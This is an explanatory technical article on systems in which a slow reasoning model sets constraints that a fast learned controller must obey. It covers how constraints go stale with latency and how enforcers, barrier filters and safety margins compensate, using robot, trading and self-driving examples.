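# Slow reasoning monitors over fast learned policies, and what happens when their constraints go out of date

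## What is a slow monitor over a fast policy?

Many robots, automated trading systems and software agents that operate tools split control between two components that run at very different speeds. A small learned controller chooses actions many times a second, while a larger model or a person checks the situation every few seconds and sets limits on what the controller may do. The characteristic weakness of this arrangement is that the world can change between two of the slow component's decisions, leaving the controller held to a limit that no longer fits.

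A delivery robot in a hospital might have a controller that picks a new wheel speed 50 times a second, and a language model that takes 2 seconds to judge from a camera snapshot whether the corridor ahead is open. If the snapshot shows an empty corridor and a nurse pushes a bed into it one second later, the model will still answer "open" a second after that, because it correctly judged a snapshot that is now out of date. Distance sensors may still keep the robot from hitting the bed, but they can't detect that the robot should leave the corridor clear for a patient on the way to surgery.

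### The parts and their names

The *fast policy* is the learned controller or agent that chooses actions at a high rate, here the wheel controller. The *slow monitor* is the reasoning model or person that judges the situation and sets or revises *constraints*, which are limits on the fast policy's actions, such as a forbidden region, a price band or a permission. A separate *enforcer* applies the current constraint to every action, and it must be simple enough to keep up with the fast policy. For example, in the robot navigation system in *From Words to Safety* (2025), a language module runs only when a new safety instruction arrives, while a filter checks the robot's motion at every control step.

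A *fallback* is an action or plan that the designers know in advance to be safe, for use when the monitor's answer is missing or negative. The delivery robot's fallback might be to stop beside the wall. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, an automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The instructor understood the emergency but could not fly the student's jet, while the automatic system only had to predict the impact and carry out one prepared manoeuvre. Engineers in this field often call the fast component that watches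 the aircraft's state a "monitor", but it does the job of the enforcer rather than the slow monitor.

A *blocking check* must finish before the action runs. An *asynchronous check* runs alongside the action or after it, so the fast policy doesn't have to wait. With a blocking check before every action, the delivery robot would take one action every two seconds instead of 100. Some published robots do wait like this. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) lists one navigation system that waits 1.75 seconds for its vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) and another that waits 9.07 seconds.

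Researchers use the terms "synchronous" and "asynchronous" loosely. *UniFS* (2026) classes the robot systems HiRT and RoboDual as asynchronous, with a slow module and a fast one running at different rates. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classes both as synchronous, because the fast module still has to wait for the slow one's updates. The second, stricter usage is more helpful for safety because it shows whether one module has to wait for the other.

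### Why divide the work?

The reason to use a reasoning model is to handle situations that nobody listed beforehand. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that should not land because its landing zone is covered in burning debris, even though its ordinary controller is able to land there.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such judgement adds. In its system, CORE, a vision-language model looks at a robot's camera images and writes safety rules for the place the robot is in, such as keeping away from the floor around a wet-floor sign. The researchers gave simulated robots goals that led them into hazards. CORE prevented the violation in 93.3% of those runs. Rules that a language model wrote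 before deployment, without seeing the place, prevented it in 16.6%, and plain obstacle avoidance prevented it in none. The researchers chose the goals to provoke violations, so these are not rates to expect in ordinary use.

The judgement is slow, though. CORE's model took 4.1 seconds on average to answer, while its controller ran every 0.1 seconds. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) notes that in tests by Sinha's group, GPT-4 took 18.88 seconds on average to assess one anomaly when reasoning step by step. Sinha's group also had a fast detector that ran 20 times a second. It only measured how far a scene differed from recorded scenes, so it could flag something unusual at once but could not determine whether it was dangerous.

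In 2026 general-purpose models began to issue low-level robot commands directly, without a separate fast policy. Dong and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outranked 40 public robot policies on RoboDojo, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. But the simulator pauses while the model computes, and in one evaluation on RoboDojo, 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion took an average of 55 minutes of computation.

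*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without the pause. Eight vision-language models steered a simulated robot through busy city streets, first with the world frozen during each model call and then with it moving. The robot reached its destination about as often either way (91.3% of trips frozen, 94.1% moving). But the share of trips completed without any collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose from 3.31 to 40.68 per trip. About 84% of the collisions in the moving world happened while a model was still computing its answer, and the set-up had no fast policy that could have moved the robot out of the way. Collisions during the robot's own actions also nearly doubled, to 6.38 per trip, as one would expect if those actions were based on outdated observations. The prompts also differed between the two conditions, however, so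 timing may not explain all of this increase.

Faster models narrow the speed gap between the monitor and the policy. Chen and Chandra's system, AlphaAdj, reads a single caution score from the output probabilities of a fairly small model and gets its answer in 0.158 seconds. They also tested the stronger GPT-5.6 offline on five matched pairs of scenes. It separated a person from an object far more sharply, with a mean difference in score of 0.80 against the smaller model's 0.14, but it was too slow for the live system. Designers have a reason to keep both components as long as the models that assess scenes better are also slower.

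### Robots, markets and software agents

For robots, *UniFS* gives typical rates of 1 to 5 updates a second for the slow module and 20 to 50 actions a second for the fast one. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports that one pass takes about 319 milliseconds for its slow module and 4.6 milliseconds for its action module. The slow module in such designs usually passes down a goal or a summary of the scene rather than a limit, but the timing problem is the same. Models that write out their reasoning about safety, as CORE does, take longer. A robot's constraint is often a region of floor, and the robot's usual fallback is to stop.

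In trading, the fast policy is an algorithm that sends and cancels orders. Prices update continuously, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, warns that a model which interprets charts and news together is slow enough that its picture of the market may be out of date when the agent acts. The slow monitor is a risk manager or a reasoning model that sets a price band or a position limit, and the enforcer checks each order against it. As a fallback, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. The regulation's chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, in the UK text, allows five seconds between an event and the alert to staff, and an algorithm can send many orders in that time. Academic designs often leave the enforcer out. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined 15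 language-model trading schemes and found none that described a halt which bypasses the model. Of the seven with released code, none enforced a stop-loss or position limit outside the model.

A tool-using agent edits files, sends messages or runs commands. It may take a step every few seconds, since each step usually needs a model call. Its slow monitor is either a second model, which can take about as long as the agent, or a person, who can take minutes or hours. The constraint is a permission, such as being allowed to write in one folder. The enforcer is ordinary code that allows or refuses each call, and the fallback is to leave the step undone and ask. Because the monitor can be nearly as fast as the agent, waiting for a check slows the agent relatively less than it would slow a robot that acts 50 times a second. The nearest measured example is LEASH, a system Dong and colleagues describe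 for language models that control a robot arm. It checks the task, each action and each irreversible operation, and adds less than 2% to the running time.

### Latency and the age of a constraint

*Latency* is the time between an observation and the moment the judgement based on it takes effect. The model's computing time is usually the largest part, but image capture, the network and any queue for the model also contribute. The *age of a constraint* currently in force is the time since the observation it is based on.

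For the delivery robot, let the monitor take a new snapshot as soon as it finishes with the last one. At 0 seconds it takes snapshot A. At 2 seconds its judgement is ready, the enforcer adopts constraint A, and the monitor takes snapshot B. Constraint A is therefore 2 seconds old when it takes effect. Over the next 2 seconds the fast policy takes 100 actions under it, the first on information 2 seconds old and the last on information almost 4 seconds old. At 4 seconds constraint B replaces it, already 2 seconds old in its turn. The age climbs from 2 to 4 seconds, drops back to 2 and climbs again, with an average of 3. In general,

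$$\text{maximum age} = \text{latency} + \text{update interval},$$

where the update interval is the time between the adoption of one constraint and the adoption of the next.

The rule is older than language models. Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides (2015), in *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management*, studied sensors that report over a network. They define age as $\Delta(t) = t - U(t)$, where $U(t)$ is the time stamp of the newest report to have arrived. Just before report $k$ arrives, the age reaches its peak,

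$$A_k = T_{k-1} + Y_k,$$

where $T_{k-1}$ is the time the previous report spent in the system and $Y_k$ is the time between the two arrivals. The subscripts matter when latency varies. If the robot's monitor needs 2 seconds for one judgement and 5 for the next, the first constraint reaches an age of 7 seconds, so a good average latency can hide a bad worst case.

The table applies the rule to three published systems, assuming each starts a new observation as soon as it finishes the last. For CORE and *Acting While Understanding*, the slow figure covers only the model, so the true ages would be somewhat higher.

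| System | One fast step | One slow answer | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot (example) | 0.02 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| CORE, Ravichandran and colleagues | 0.1 s | 4.1 s | 8.2 s |
| AlphaAdj, Chen and Chandra | 0.017 s | 0.158 s | 0.32 s |
| *Acting While Understanding* | 0.012 s | 0.319 s | 0.64 s |

More frequent updates help even when each answer takes just as long. If the delivery robot's monitor started a new call every half-second and ran several in parallel, the maximum age would fall from 4 seconds to 2.5. No schedule could bring it below 2 seconds, because each call still takes that long. A blocking check doesn't remove this latency either, since the one action it releases is still based on an observation 2 seconds old.

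Published time limits do not all start counting from the same moment. Chen and Chandra discard a caution score more than 1.8 seconds after the answer arrives, rather than after the camera image is taken. With their fast model, the difference is only 0.158 seconds. On the delivery robot, the same limit would let a constraint get 3.8 seconds older than its image before the enforcer dropped it.

A *stale constraint* is one that would be different if the monitor computed it from the current state of the world. An old constraint is not necessarily stale. If builders have shut the corridor for a week, a judgement of "closed" is still correct after 4 seconds. The judgement of "open" that didn't account for the hospital bed was stale before the enforcer adopted it, and it stayed in force for 100 actions.

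When a judgement may be out of date, a system can keep a safety margin, change what the fast policy does while it waits, or refuse to act on a judgement past a certain age. Each option makes the system somewhat slower or less useful. Designers also have to decide how long to wait for a good judgement. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot models, points out that the time a system spends diagnosing a danger may cause the collision it was trying to prevent. But hurrying also carries risks. In 3.3% of CORE's simulated runs, the model missed a hazard at the critical moment and recognised it only on a later look, when the robot had already gone wrong. A faster model would have looked again sooner, though a more careful one might have seen the hazard the first time.

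## How does a slow model's judgement become a limit on a fast policy?

A reasoning model answers with a sentence, a label or a number, and a wheel controller can't execute a sentence. Enforcing the answer requires turning it into a test that simple code can run on every action. Control engineers already used such tests for autopilots and other controllers that they could not fully verify. Some recent robots keep such code and let a language or vision model write the limit it applies. Others have no enforcement code between the two models, and the fast policy has learned to respond to the slow model's output.

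### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture combines two controllers with a switch. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller, which may be complex and adaptive and needs no guarantee, and a high-assurance controller, which keeps the system safe but possibly performs less well. A decision module monitors the system's state and the proposed actions, and selects which controller to use. The high-performance controller is the fast policy, the high-assurance controller carries out the fallback, and the decision module is the enforcer.

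The decision module can't simply wait for a broken rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. They therefore separate the constraint set $C_A$, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from a smaller safe set $C_S$, which contains the states from which the backup controller can obey the rules from then on. At each step the decision module predicts the next state $F(x, u_{\text{des}})$ from the current state $x$ and the proposed action $u_{\text{des}}$, and applies this switching rule:

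$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if } F(x, u_{\text{des}}) \in C_S \\ u_{\text{b}}(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup controller's action. Suppose the system starts inside $C_S$. If the proposed action passes the test, the next state is in $C_S$ because the module has just checked it. If it fails, the next state is in $C_S$ because the backup controller, by definition, stays there. The same reasoning applies at the next step, and so on. The argument uses no fact about the fast policy, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a human pilot.

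The guarantee assumes that the prediction is right and that the switch works. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that it holds only if the decision module and the backup controller run in every control cycle, so a crash of the operating system they run on can void it. The system's state also changes between checks. A common remedy, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the safe region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long a step lasts. For a delivery robot that moves at up to 1.5 metres per second and checks every 0.02 seconds, that margin is 3 centimetres.

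When a slow monitor revises a constraint, $C_A$ changes, and so does $C_S$. Engineers can compute $C_S$ in advance, which makes each check quick, but updating it for a new constraint takes a lot of computation. Alternatively, the enforcer can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check whether it violates a constraint. Hobbs and colleagues recommend simulation where the surroundings change, because a new constraint only changes an input to the simulation, although long predictions are less accurate. Checking also takes time, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions designs that verify whole sequences of commands while the system runs and use a stored safe sequence if the verification times out.

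### Changing the action as little as possible

A Simplex switch can be rough. Hobbs and colleagues mention the discomfort of riding in a car whose safety system can only brake at full force. A filter that uses a control barrier function corrects the action gradually instead. The designer chooses a function $h$ such that a state $x$ is safe when $h(x) \geq 0$, and the value of $h$ acts as the remaining safety margin.

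At the boundary, where $h(x) = 0$, the requirement is that $h$ must not be decreasing. Enforcing only that would leave the correction to the last moment, so the usual condition applies everywhere in the safe set:

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes under action $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. With a large margin the system may approach the boundary quickly. As the margin shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the allowed action nearest to the proposed one:

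$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of actions the machine can physically perform. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the nearest allowed action is that action itself, and the filter changes nothing.

Let the delivery robot drive straight towards a parked bed, with a constraint to stay at least 1 metre away. If $d$ is the distance to the bed, the margin is $h = d - 1$. The action $u$ is the robot's speed towards the bed, so the margin shrinks at that speed and $\dot{h} = -u$. The condition becomes $u \leq \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second:

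| Distance to bed | Margin $h$ | Highest allowed speed | Policy proposes | Filter sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

If the policy kept commanding 1.5 metres per second, the margin would shrink as $h(t) = 3e^{-0.5t}$, approaching zero without reaching it. The robot would never need to brake harder than 0.75 metres per second squared. A Simplex switch on the same robot would intervene later than the barrier filter and brake harder. With brakes that can decelerate the robot at 1 metre per second squared, the switch would leave the speed unchanged until the robot was about 2.1 metres from the bed, and then brake fully.

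Hobbs and colleagues also require that, from every state in the safe set, at least one available action satisfies the condition. A slow monitor can break this requirement. Suppose it reports the bed only when the robot is 1.5 metres away and still moving at 1.5 metres per second. Stopping takes 1.125 metres, so the robot ends up less than 40 centimetres from the bed, whatever the filter does. The mathematical guarantee therefore covers only limits that reach the enforcer while the robot still has room to obey them.

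An enforcer also cannot enforce limits it has not been given. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a car whose faulty planner skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted zones or used up its travel budget. A Simplex enforcer that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as with no enforcer. A check that also made predictions about checkpoints, zones and budget raised the completion rate to 73%. It took less than a tenth of a millisecond per step, so time was not the obstacle. In this simulation the researchers could write down the missing rules beforehand, but a model has to supply the constraint where nobody can do that.

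### Constraints from language and pictures

The navigation system in *From Words to Safety* gives its language model a small role. GPT-4o runs only when an instruction arrives, and it fills in a template with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" becomes a forbidden region around anything recognised as a car. For a vaguer request, such as being quiet around a bed, the model has to choose a distance or speed itself. A vision module then finds the object in the camera images, uses depth measurements to place it in a 3D map, and projects it onto the floor plan.

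Each template now gives a number that the enforcer can compute, such as the distance to the car minus the buffer, or the speed limit minus the current speed. The smallest of these numbers serves as $h$. The enforcer simulates a batch of possible command sequences and finds the one with the largest worst-case margin. One version works like Simplex, switching to that sequence when the proposed action leaves too little margin, and takes about 2 milliseconds. The other looks for a safe action close to the proposed one and takes about 10 milliseconds. Both fit within the controller's 50-millisecond cycle.

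The researchers tested the system in 12 simulated homes, gardens and public rooms. GPT-4o filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. The robot stayed out of forbidden regions in every run, compared with 25% of runs using a filter that accounted only for physical obstacles. It kept to speed limits in 93% of runs, compared with 17%. With vague instructions, such as taking extra care near stairs, it broke no constraint but reached its goal in only 60% of runs. The other 40% timed out, either because the vision module had marked too much space as forbidden or because the filter kept overriding the route. A real robot obeyed an instruction not to go under a standing desk in a cluttered office. In the simulations, however, every instruction arrived before the robot moved, the scene stayed still and the sensors were perfect, so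 the results show that the translation works but not that it would keep up with a changing room. The filter also predicts only a short way ahead and samples only some futures, so it has no formal guarantee.

Some unwanted outcomes are easier to show than to describe. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint with a picture, such as a photograph of sweets lying in a part of the table that should stay clear. The system uses a world model, a network that has learned to predict how a scene changes after an action, and a second network that measures how closely a scene resembles the picture. Labelled examples set the threshold at which the resemblance counts as a failure. A filter estimates whether a proposed action would lead to the forbidden outcome and, if so, substitutes an action it has learned for avoiding that outcome. The researchers trained the filter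 inside the world model's predictions, using a different randomly chosen image as the constraint each time, so a user can swap the picture while the robot is in use, without retraining.

In a simulated driving task, the AnySafe filter kept the car out of the forbidden area in 92.4% of runs that began in a safe state. A comparable filter trained for one fixed area did so in 90.8%, so AnySafe's flexibility did not reduce safety there. In another test, a person steered a real robot arm to sweep small objects across a table. When the forbidden region lay between two that the fixed filters had learned, only AnySafe detected the danger. But it works only for images like those the world model was trained on, and even in the simple driving task about one run in 13 ended in the forbidden area, although a safe course existed.

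*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) goes further and puts the language inside the enforcer. At every step, the filter reads the camera images and a constraint such as "avoid the milk box", and a learned critic estimates the worst margin that would follow from the proposed action. Encoding the images and text takes about 42 milliseconds, and running the critic and computing a replacement action adds less than 1 millisecond. The total just fits within the 50 milliseconds between actions for a robot arm that acts 20 times a second. Searching for the safe action nearest to the proposed one takes about 220 milliseconds, so in the main experiments the simulator had to wait for the filter.

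The results are much weaker than for a barrier function with known distances. With camera input, collisions with the named objects fell from 76% of runs to 46% when the arm moved a block, and from 84% to 72% when it wiped a table. Success at moving the block fell from 100% to 40%. Using the learned safe action directly, which fits the time limit, gave slightly fewer collisions (44% and 66%), so the time limit does not explain why this filter is unreliable. Vision is part of the problem, since collisions in the wiping task fell to 48% with exact object positions.

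The filter responded to whether the constraint named an object, but hardly at all for objects it had never seen. When a scripted controller steered the arm towards an object in the block-moving scenes, the arm touched the object in 26% of runs if the constraint named it and in 74% if it did not. For objects the filter had never seen, the figures were 52% and 60%.

A filter that perfectly enforces a model's judgement will also enforce the model's mistakes. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether general vision-language models could define the failures for such a filter. They showed eleven models 500 images, half of which contained a violation. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the violations and 95% of the safe scenes, while GPT-5.5 recognised 53% and 91%. The researchers therefore trained the filter on exact distances from the simulator instead. They did not test any GPT-6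 model.

### Goals and corrections that the policy learns to follow

In most robots that combine a slow and a fast model, the slow model sends a goal or a summary of the scene instead of a limit. The goal is a short command in words, and the summary is an internal vector, a list of numbers. The fast model has learned from demonstrations to turn this input into movement. NVIDIA's GR00T, for example, pairs a vision-language model with a smaller action module. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboThink*, write the general form as

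$$a \sim A(\,\cdot \mid P(o, \ell),\, o,\, \ell\,),$$

where $P$ is the perception module, $o$ the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $A$ the action module that produces the action $a$. The output of $P$ makes some actions more likely than others. Nothing in the expression rules an action out.

*RoboThink* tests the limits of such guidance. A reasoning model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, watches a robot at work and influences the policy in two ways. One is to rewrite the instruction when the robot is doing the wrong task. A policy in the middle of the wrong task usually can't follow a new instruction, because its training contained no such situation. The robot therefore reverses its movements with the gripper open before starting again. When the user changed the task partway through, this raised the success rate from 7% to 91%.

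The second route corrects the movement itself. The researchers added a small hidden error to every motion command, which made the hand drift to one side, for example. The reasoning model compares the commanded motion with the actual motion and sends feedback such as "push right, slightly", which the action module has learned to use. Success on simulated tasks rose from 9% to 87% when the error was the same in every run, and from 42% to 84% when it varied from run to run. Each call to the reasoning model takes about 8 seconds, during which the robot stands still. Between calls, the policy acts on the latest guidance, which stays in force if the next call fails. When the error reversed halfway through a run, success was 71%, because the guidance could not reflect the change until the next call.

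A safety filter could not have produced these large gains, because blocking bad actions does not tell a robot how to do its task. But the gains depend on training the policy to use the feedback. When Zhang and colleagues put the same feedback into the prompt of a policy without this training, its success with the varying error fell from 42% to 16%. The policy moved in the same direction even when the feedback described the opposite error. When there was no error, adding an irrelevant 38-word note cut its success from 96% to 51%. Tabbara and colleagues likewise found that adding a safety constraint to a robot policy's instruction can have little effect on its actions.

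Guidance of this kind therefore influences the policy but doesn't enforce a limit on it. After training, the policy followed the feedback closely, but no component checked its actions and replaced the wrong ones. A learned filter can also misjudge an action, as the collision rates above show, but the policy can't bypass it, because actions pass through the filter before they reach the motors. A designer can use both, with the slow model guiding the policy and an enforcer checking the policy's actions.

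### Rules and snapshots

How quickly a constraint goes out of date depends on what the slow monitor puts in it. "Keep a metre from people" is a rule that the enforcer applies by using its sensors to check the current distance to the nearest person at every step. "This corridor is free" is a snapshot, based on the image that the monitor saw. If someone steps in front of the delivery robot, the enforcer applies the rule to that person within a fiftieth of a second, provided the sensors can recognise people, but the statement about the corridor stays the same until the monitor's next answer takes effect.

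In trading, if the last price is \$100, a monitor could set a rule that forbids orders more than 5% away from the latest price, or it could use a snapshot of the price to forbid orders outside the band from \$95 to \$105. The two constraints are identical at first. If the price then jumps to \$120, the rule's limits move with it, but the fixed band still allows a sale at \$96, which is 20% below the market. For a software agent, permission to write only in one folder is a rule, and the finding that nobody else is editing a file is a snapshot.

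Rules would always be preferable if the enforcer could check everything that matters, but it can check only what its fast sensors measure. The designers could make the robot leave the corridor whenever any bed enters, instead of having a model judge which beds need it clear. With this cruder rule, they would have to accept that the robot also makes way for empty beds. Otherwise they have to rely on the monitor's latest snapshot.

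Many constraints combine a lasting rule with an observation that can go out of date. The template in *From Words to Safety* is a rule, but the filter also needs the object's position, which is only as recent as the map. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning with an Explicit Constraint Space* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of written safety rules, from which a small model selects those that apply to the task and the robot's current scene. The rule about carrying liquids near electronics can stay unchanged for years, but the decision that it doesn't apply to a particular table comes from one image and becomes wrong as soon as someone puts a laptop there.

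## How do constraints go stale, and how much margin makes up for it?

A constraint can go stale because the scene changes, as when someone puts a laptop on a table. It can also go stale while the scene stays the same, because someone revises the rule behind it or withdraws a permission. Cameras and distance sensors can detect many changes to the scene. They can't detect a revised rule, but the people who revised it can send the robot the new version at once. The robot may not learn of a withdrawn permission, because a patient who agreed to let it into the room may change their mind without telling anyone.

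Any of these changes can leave the constraint too loose, so it permits something that is now unsafe or unwelcome, or too tight, so it forbids something that is now acceptable.

| What changes | Constraint now too loose | Constraint now too tight |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | A bed enters a corridor that the monitor judged open | A corridor that the monitor judged blocked has cleared |
| The rule | The hospital doubles the required distance from patients, and the robot keeps to the old one | The hospital opens a ward to robots at night, and the robot still goes round it |
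| The permission | A patient no longer wants the robot in the room, and it comes in | A patient who had refused now wants lunch brought in, and the robot waits outside |

A constraint that is too loose is usually more dangerous than one that is too tight, although a tight one can also do harm if, for example, the robot is carrying urgent medicine. A safety margin forbids more actions, so it helps when a constraint is too loose but makes the error worse when it is too tight. Newer information reduces both errors.

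### Filters built once, at the start of a task

Some robot arms use the same safety constraints for a whole task, computed before the arm first moves, because the vision-language model that identifies obstacles for their safety filters is too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse these filters perform when an obstacle moves. It used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm handles objects among obstacles, and added versions in which an obstacle slides across the scene for 1.5 seconds and then stops. The arm can move faster than the obstacle, so it should be able to avoid a collision if its filter has current positions.

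The researchers tested the same robot policy with no filter, with a static filter, and with their system, KNOWS. The static filter received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updated it. It was the researchers' own stand-in for earlier filters, which they did not run. KNOWS updates the position of every object 20 times a second. The table gives averages over the four groups of tasks.

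| | Runs with a collision, obstacle still | Runs with a collision, obstacle moving | Tasks completed without collision, obstacle moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 82% | 76% | 21% |
| Filter built at the start | 21% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 27% | 56% |

The filter built at the start prevented about three quarters of the collisions with still obstacles and hardly any of those with moving ones. In three of the four groups, the arm hit the moving obstacle about as often with this filter as with none. After the obstacle moved, the constraint still kept the arm out of the obstacle's old position and let it into the new one. With still obstacles, KNOWS did slightly worse than the simpler filter, presumably because it had to estimate positions from camera images.

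KNOWS is fast enough because it uses the policy's own attention to distinguish the target from obstacles, instead of running a separate model. If the filter treated the target as an obstacle, the arm couldn't pick it up. Park and colleagues found that they could identify the target from the policy's attention weights, which determine which parts of the image influence the next action. Reading these weights takes 0.8 milliseconds. If no object stands out clearly, KNOWS treats them all as obstacles, which may make the constraint too tight. A small vision network finds the objects' new positions at each step, but the system measures their shapes only once, because rigid objects keep their shape. The whole filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available.

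Even so, more than a quarter of the runs with KNOWS ended in a collision. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can still hit things, and the tracked positions are sometimes wrong. The filter also uses each object's latest measured position without predicting its motion, so some margin has to cover how far the object moves before the arm responds.

### Rate times age

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least a distance $D$ from a person, and the enforcer knows only where that person was $A$ seconds ago. If nobody in the building moves faster than $r$, the person is now somewhere within $rA$ of the old position. A robot that stays $D + rA$ from the old position is therefore at least $D$ from the person, whichever way the person went. The extra margin $m$ has to cover the greatest age that the information reaches:

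$$m \;\geq\; r_{\max} \times A_{\max} \;=\; r_{\max} \times (\text{latency} + \text{update interval}).$$

No smaller margin would do in the worst case, because the person may walk straight towards the robot the whole time.

The robot's constraint can be up to 4 seconds old, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 6.4 metres. If a tracker supplies positions that are never more than 0.1 seconds old, the person covers only 0.16 metres. To keep the robot the required 1 metre away, the forbidden circle around each person must therefore have a radius of 7.4 metres with the slow constraint and 1.16 metres with the tracker. The larger circle has about 40 times the area. In a corridor 3 metres wide, it would block a stretch more than 14 metres long around each person, while the smaller circle would let the robot pass someone walking close to the wall.

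The robot can use the smaller circle and still take its rules from the slow monitor, as long as the tracker supplies the positions. The rule and the positions each have their own age and rate of change, so for a constraint that depends on several facts the bound becomes

$$m \;\geq\; \sum_i r_i A_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the fastest that fact $i$ can shift the edge of the forbidden region, and $A_i$ is the greatest age of the robot's information about it. A rule that stays the same adds nothing to the sum, even if it is weeks old. KNOWS uses the same division when it measures shapes once and positions at every step. The expensive case is a slow model that supplies a fast-changing fact. If a person's position were as old as CORE's judgements can become, 8.2 seconds, the margin would have to be 13 metres. With AlphaAdj's 0.32 seconds it would be half a metre.

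A margin around the people in a snapshot does not cover someone who was out of view. To be safe against a nurse who comes through a door, the robot has to assume a person was standing just behind the door when the camera took the image, and apply the same 6.4 metres there. The bound also covers only the time before the robot reacts. The delivery robot needs another 1.5 seconds to stop from full speed, during which it travels just over a metre and a person walking towards it covers a further 2.4 metres.

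### Safe distances for cars and machines

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, puts the waiting and the braking into one formula. It comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which asks how far a car must stay behind the one in front so that it cannot hit it, whatever the front car does. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car does not respond for a time $\rho$, accelerates throughout that time, and only then brakes. The minimum safe distance is

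$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration, $b_r$ is the braking it can be relied on to apply, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds. The third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

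Let both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$ metres per second squared. For a response time of half a second,

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 = 40.4 \text{ m}.$$

For 2 seconds,

$$d_{\min} = 40 + 4 + \frac{24^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 40 + 4 + 72 - 25 = 91 \text{ m}.$$

A car that responded instantly would still need a gap of 25 metres, because it brakes less hard than the car in front. With a response time of 4 seconds, it would need 169 metres.

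Each extra second of response time adds more than 30 metres to the required distance here, although the cars travel only 20 metres per second, because the calculation assumes that the rear car accelerates while it waits and then has to brake from a higher speed. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, explains that they allow any behaviour during the response time, so the calculation has to assume the worst case, full acceleration. If an enforcer kept the car from speeding up until the answer arrived, the terms with $a$ would disappear and the distance for a 2-second response would fall from 91 to 65 metres.

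*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rules, also covers two cars driving towards each other, where both may speed up before either brakes. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 4, they need 131 metres between them with a half-second response time and 232 metres with a 2-second one.

The response time $\rho$ has to include the whole delay between the event and the braking. If a car braked for the vehicle ahead only when a reasoning model reported the danger, $\rho$ would be at least the maximum age of the model's judgement, and a maximum age of 4 seconds would require the 169-metre gap. An enforcer that measures the gap by radar can respond in a fraction of a second. The reasoning model can then set a larger gap for an icy road, because road conditions change much more slowly than the distance to the next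 car.

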